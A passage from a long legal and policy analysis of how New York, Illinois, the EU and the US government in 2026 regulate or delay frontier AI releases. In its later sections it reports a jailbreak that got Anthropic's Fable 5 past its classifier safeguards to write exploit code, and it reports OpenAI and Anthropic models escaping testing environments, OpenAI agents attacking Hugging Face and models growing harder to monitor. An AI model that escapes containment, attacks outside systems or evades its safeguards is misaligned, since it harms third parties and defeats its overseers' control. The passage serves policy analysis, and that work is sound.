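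If the office required developers to publish their transparency reports 30 days before release, the rule would conflict with section 1421, which lets a developer publish the report when it deploys the model. An agency generally cannot use a rule to take away a choice that the statute gives.

New York's courts have also stopped agencies from making major policy on their own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly considered such restrictions without agreeing on any. A developer could make a similar argument against a waiting period, because the legislature passed a limit on releases and then repealed it.

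A rule requiring advance notice would have a better chance. The office might, for example, require developers to tell it about a planned release two weeks ahead, which is arguably just a reporting requirement. A developer that decided to launch at short notice would have to wait, but most developers could send the notice while they were still testing the model and lose no time. The office also could not forbid the release, regardless of what it learned.

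The office could also ask for more in the disclosure statement, which must contain all the information the office requires. Developers must renew the statement when that information materially changes. If the office asked for a list of frontier models, with safety information about each, a developer would arguably have to file a new statement before deploying a new model, but it would not have to wait after filing. Making developers wait for the office to review or approve a model would almost certainly require a new statute, because the law gives the office no power to reject a filing or delay a release.

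### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. At the signing, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reports. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. It combines SB 53's framework and transparency report with New York's 72-hour deadline and filing requirement. Like those two laws, it does not ban dangerous releases.

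The outside audit is new, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a step from transparency to independent verification. Under section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year from January 1, 2028. The auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

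The auditor can see the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, along with other materials it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can keep its redactions even if these officials ask for the report, whereas New York's earlier print allowed only redactions that federal law required.

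SB 315 lets a developer deploy a model without an audit result or despite a bad one, and the auditor cannot order the developer to fix anything. The developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to have an audit, but not for a bad result. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 was much stricter because it would have required a developer to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

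The timing also limits what an audit can do. If a developer skipped a promised test before a release in February, the auditor might not report it until December, after customers had used the model for ten months.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed section 10, including the framework the company wrote for itself, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. Morrison Foerster overstates the requirement by calling it "safety audits of frontier AI models".

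An audit could still delay a release indirectly. A developer must comply with its framework, and an auditor's list of deviations would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case. The penalty is again up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. If the developer kept claiming to have followed its framework, that could be a separate violation. A company that expects an auditor to check its records may therefore finish its promised tests before launch, even if this takes a few more weeks. It could also promise in its framework to pause releases after a bad audit, and it would then have to keep that promise until it changed the framework.

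New York may bring back the audit that it dropped in 2025. In May 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill, S10373, that would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the new office, which could also revoke accreditation. This would give the state more control over the quality of audits than Illinois has, but a developer could still release a model if the audit found problems.

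## The European Union: the AI Act and the general-purpose AI code

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to restrict a frontier model or take it off the market, a power that no official has under SB 53. A voluntary code that supplements the Act also contains a ban on unacceptably risky releases, similar to the bans that California and New York dropped. But neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

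### The binding Act and the voluntary code

The Act applies directly in every EU country. It has separate rules for AI *systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, and for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into their systems. The strictest model rules cover models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk that the most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models' developers, which the Act calls providers.

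Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code, or in some other way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Of the code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security deals with systemic risk.

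A signatory that breaks the code has not necessarily broken the Act, so to fine it, the Commission would have to show that it violated one of the Act's duties. But the signatory would have lost its simplest evidence of compliance and would have to explain why its own approach was good enough.

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

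### What the Act requires

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The Act's introductory text explains that providers usually know early, because they have to reserve computing power well before a large training run (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its training ends, whereas SB 53 requires a report on a particular model only at deployment.

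The notification does not interrupt training. It only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The provider can argue in the same filing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk without a notification from the provider.

Article 55 contains the main safety duties for these models. Providers must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), providers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market and can use internal or independent testers.

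The Act does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. A provider that released a model with an obvious danger and no safeguards would probably violate Article 55. The Commission would find it harder to show a violation if the provider had taken some precautions and the dispute was over whether they were sufficient.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers internal use. A provider counts as having placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part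 7* (2024) notes. A company that used an unreleased model to help design its successor would presumably argue that this was research.

### One model's path through the code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* turns these general duties into specific steps with deadlines. For example, if a new company signs the code and decides on March 1, 2027 to train a model above the threshold, it has to notify the Commission by March 15.

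If the company notifies on the last day, it has until April 12 to adopt a *Safety and Security Framework*, the European counterpart of SB 53's frontier AI framework. The company's own management approves it, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets out risk levels, the safeguards the company would need at each level, and estimates of when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached.

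The company must also adopt the framework at least two weeks before release. For a company that has no framework, this works a little like a waiting period, but the two weeks start when its own management approves the document, not when the AI Office receives it. A company that already has a suitable framework would apparently not have to wait.

During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for example after using a certain amount of computing power. Before release, it must do a full assessment, which always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the company tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It then decides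 whether the risk is acceptable.

If the developer decides to go ahead, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each. This lets the AI Office check some of the evidence, whereas SB 53 requires only summaries.

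Measure 7.7 of the code requires the company to give the AI Office access to the report "by the time" it places the model on the market. For a release on October 1, the report is due that day. The company can send it up to 15 business days late, by October 22, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A company that does this must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any information about major changes in the risks.

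A provider can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to reply or finish reading the report. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that follows the Act closely, describes the report as "mandatory" and due "prior to release". That fairly summarizes what signatories usually have to do, but the code is voluntary and allows a full report to arrive three weeks after launch.

The company's duties continue after release. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before it offers the changed version. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. If a model's weights are stolen, the company must report the theft within five days. Unlike SB 53, the code requires this report even if nobody is hurt.

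The code is mainly a way to inform the regulator, and the public may see much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### The company's decision not to proceed

Measure 4.2 is the strictest part of the code. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon may not be, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going further. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

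Companies apply this bar themselves, as they would have under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. As written, it is broader than either because it covers development as well as release. If a company found halfway through training that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that its security was too weak to prevent the model's theft, it would have to deal with the risk before continuing.

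The company decides what counts as acceptable. It defines the levels of risk, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. The code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring that the levels be measurable, that at least one be higher than the model has reached, and that the company leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. These rules would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which concerned an ability that OpenAI could not definitively measure.

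The company also has to justify its decision to the AI Office, which can compare it with other signatories' decisions. That gives companies a reason to be careful. But the AI Office may get the explanation only on the day of release, when the company has already announced the model and customers are waiting.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also treated release as the company's decision. After several AI companies warned about their own technology, she said that the warnings might be marketing, but that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Standards that companies apply to themselves are weakest when competition pushes them to release products they have not tested enough, which she also saw as a clear danger.

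In November 2026, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in a letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They said the EU should be able to verify these declarations, including those about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

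### What the Commission must show before it stops a model

If the Commission disagrees with a company's decision, it can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It can start by asking for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* gives the text of this power.

The AI Office can then test the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. It can do this if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation.

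The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for this access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are doing.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not rule this out, but the Commission has no duty to do so, and starting an evaluation does not oblige the provider to wait for the result before releasing the model.

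Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The text does not attach this condition to requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

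Read literally, the Act therefore lets the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to ask for better safeguards. A court might be reluctant to accept that, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately. The Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough, most obviously by evaluating the model. Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* notes. These normally include a statement of reasons and at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

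Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a recall, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses this or any other requested measure. The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds information or access, or breaks the rules on models. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

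Since August 10, 2026, the procedural regulation has also given the Commission a faster route. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order *interim measures*, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the provider has broken the Act.

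This is the Commission's clearest power to block a model before release, but the Commission could not use it against a model that seemed dangerous if the provider appeared to have met all its duties. The Commission would also have to learn about the problem in time, and the Model Report might not arrive until launch day.

A provider could also challenge the regulation itself. As an implementing act, it can fill in the details of the AI Act but not add important new powers. The Commission based the regulation on two articles that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither obviously covers banning a model from sale. The Commission could reply that an urgent order is a normal part of enforcement and that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models.

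A less confrontational option is for the provider to offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, which the Commission can then make binding. If a company made a binding promise to hold a model back until new safeguards were working, it could not drop that promise by editing its own framework. This could delay a release without a formal ban, but only if the company offered the commitment.

Any restriction would apply to the EU market. A provider could still release the model in the United States and use it to develop the next one, unless losing European customers made that unprofitable.

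### The stricter check for high-risk systems

The Act does require providers of *high-risk* AI systems to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The provider must also sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which indicates compliance with EU product rules. If the provider omits any of these steps and does not correct the problem, the authorities can take the system off the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*.

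Under the Act as adopted, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, carry out the assessment themselves, so it often does not amount to prior approval. An independent body, usually a private company that a government has authorized, must take part in assessing some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside certification, such as riskier medical devices. For those products, the requirement resembles the auditor's certificate in the June 2024 version of SB 1047.

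| Question | Model with systemic risk | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties? | Meeting the compute threshold, release in the EU, a serious incident | Sale or first use in the EU |
| What must the provider do first? | Evaluate the model and mitigate its risks; signatories must also find the risks acceptable and write a Model Report | Pass a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark |
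| Who judges? | The provider first; the Commission later | The provider for most stand-alone systems; an independent body for some others |
| What if the authority or independent body is silent? | Release goes ahead | Sale goes ahead if the provider assesses itself; otherwise it stays unlawful |
| Who can stop it? | The Commission | Mainly national authorities |

The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Products can go on sale in the meantime without meeting them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Without standards, providers and assessors would have had little to check systems against.

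The recitals explain only indirectly why general-purpose models do not need a conformity assessment. Recital 97 treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A conformity assessment checks a system against the purpose its provider intends for it. That works for software that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to check it against.

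The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems by their intended use and had no special rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022, after the release of ChatGPT, the member states proposed applying the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes. The European Parliament preferred separate duties for foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and called for codes of conduct. The final Act combined binding duties with a code that spells out how to meet them.

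The argument about intended purpose does not fully justify the difference. A regulator could test any large model for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without knowing what customers will use it for. The code already expects companies to run such tests before release. The EU could have required an outside body to confirm the results, but that would have taken agreed tests and enough qualified testers.

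### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

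The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that does not respond, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The requests did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

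On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from testing environments. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits what a duty to report incidents can reveal.

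The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing and not on the market. A Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On this reading, the Commission could act after an escape but could not require better containment beforehand, at least for an unreleased model. The companies might dispute in court even its power to act after an escape. Signatories of the code have a weaker argument, since they promised to manage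 risks during development too.

The Commission's questions are a step before an investigation, although Punto Informatico's headline calls them one. Virkkunen told reporters in November that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. The November open letter urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. By late November, no evaluation, restriction or fine under the new powers had become public.

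The AI Office may not have enough people to use those powers quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it. If the AI Office had to approve each model, a staff shortage would delay releases. Under the current rules, a shortage instead means that more models go on sale before the office has examined them.

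## What stopped or delayed frontier models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two models three days after their launch. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI then paused some of its training in August and September and shelved a release planned for October. As far as is known, the information that prompted these decisions came from outside researchers, the companies' own tests, voluntary previews and incidents, and none of it came from a report required by a disclosure law.

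### The executive order of June 2

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. The announcement alarmed officials in the Trump administration, which had tried to minimize AI regulation, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. President Trump planned to sign an order about such models on May 21 but changed his mind hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Trump himself said the draft would get "in the way" of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*.

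The order that Trump signed on June 2 allows the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, while the draft would have allowed up to 90. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

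Under section 3(b)(ii), the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports generally described them as a review before public release. The public might have to wait longer, since the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before its public release.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying new models. He also said the order was meant only for models with a big jump in hacking ability, not for every new version.

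Sacks's argument works for a developer that already spends a month testing a finished model, because the government can test it at the same time and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. But a company that would have launched sooner loses time, and Sacks leaves out the period when only trusted partners have the model. The law firm Skadden was less sure that the review would cause no delay. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

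Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. Commerce used that power against Anthropic ten days later.

There is little public evidence of how developers have used the framework. An official said in August that the administration had finished it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

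### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for use in defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for potentially dangerous hacking help, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

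Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

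On June 12, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. An official said the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

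Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, inside or outside the United States, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, although the letter had not told it to do so. A ban on users in particular countries would have been much easier to obey, since Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

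Unlike SB 53, the license requirement restricted some internal use, because it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not apply to employees who were American citizens or lawful residents, so Anthropic could have kept using the models to develop new ones, though with fewer staff.

### Was access to Fable an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation, as Lawfare explains. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

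The letters also avoid much of the government's usual internal review. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In July he told a House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick cited two provisions as legal authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the bureau require a license if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it was odd to use a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign national.

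It is also doubtful that using a model remotely involves an export. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not itself a release.

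Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have long relied on three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A bill in Congress would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked the power to regulate it.

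Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through *distillation*, sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by pointing out that, for ordinary software, the rule on releases to foreign nationals in the United States exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison favours Anthropic, but less so if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

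Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". Before the letter became public, Lawfare wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The executive order and the directive gave the government very different amounts of control:

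| Question | Executive order of June 2 | Directive of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the process? | A developer's plan to give a covered model to trusted partners | Giving a foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| What must the developer do first? | Nothing, but it can offer the government up to 30 days' access | Get a license |
| Who judges? | The NSA decides which models are covered; the developer decides on release | Commerce |
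| What if the government is silent? | Release goes ahead | Access stays unlawful |
| Who can stop the model? | Nobody under the order itself | Commerce, by refusing a license |

The directive therefore imposed a prior-approval requirement on one company, beginning after release. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that it was the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed.

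### What the government wanted fixed

Amazon's technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable identified several vulnerabilities, which Anthropic described as minor and already known. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Administration officials still said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities.

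Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, but an outside expert also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking was more concerned with Anthropic's reaction, saying that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

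Officials reportedly then demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic said this was probably impossible for any developer at present, and many AI security experts agree. Anthropic had designed its safeguards to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce, and its monitoring to catch those that succeeded. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

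Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process based on technical facts. Bills before Congress would create this kind of power.

R Street suspected that the government was singling out a company it disliked. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk". An administration official gave Axios a different explanation, that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later partly supports this explanation, because GPT-5.6 reportedly had similar abilities. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after launch.

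### How Anthropic got its models back

The first relief was for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use it after determining that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The partners were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He did not mention an exemption for Fable.

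Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable came back on July 1.

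The commitments included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to DW's summary of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic also published its own list. It promised to give the government expanded pre-release access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power and staff for government testing. Some of these promises continued work it was already doing.

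This resembles information-forcing in Karkkainen's strict sense, because Anthropic escaped a harsh rule partly by agreeing to supply information. The June order had only invited developers to do so. Kessler linked the rule to the order's voluntary process when he testified in July. Asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process.

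The government could impose the controls again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter lifting them sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Where the decisive information came from

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified government officials several times of Fable's planned release and that they had not objected. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations. Anthropic says this testing took thousands of hours in total.

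Senior officials first heard about Amazon's finding after the launch. Anthropic says the directive came after the government learned of Amazon's report, and the timing fits, since Lutnick sent his letter the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

Kessler disputed this version. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House committee, saying the government had evaluated the risks itself. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the center was worried about the model's abilities despite the safeguards, but Kessler described no specific finding.

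Officials had other worries about Anthropic. The administration had approved the company's list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Amazon's finding may therefore have affected the timing more than the outcome.

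Neither Anthropic's statements nor the reconstructions by Fortune and Axios mention a legally required disclosure. Disclosures required by SB 53 would not have revealed the jailbreak that Amazon found. Anthropic's transparency report was due by launch day, before Amazon found the jailbreak. Amazon did not have to file an incident report with California because it had not developed the model. Anthropic probably would not have had to report the jailbreak either, because nobody was hurt and Fable had not deceived its developer.

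### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI previewed its three GPT-5.6 models for federal agencies in late June, and the agencies asked it not to release them publicly yet. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

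A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

OpenAI agreed and began the limited preview on June 26. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders, but described the arrangement as the best route to a broader release within weeks. The public launch came later, according to DW.

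OpenAI presented this as a request, but Anthropic had lost Fable under a directive two weeks earlier. Someone familiar with that directive had told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not defy the White House. Because officials approved each customer, the request to OpenAI worked much like a prior-approval requirement, even though OpenAI was not accused of breaking any rule.

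The delay of GPT-5.6 is also evidence against Sacks's prediction that voluntary access would not delay releases. The test is imperfect because the agencies had not finished designing the framework. But the delay came from limiting the model to trusted partners, a stage that Sacks's argument about the 30 days left out. The information that prompted the delay came from OpenAI, which had voluntarily shown the government its models.

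### OpenAI's own pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face gave the first public warning when it disclosed the attack on July 16. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

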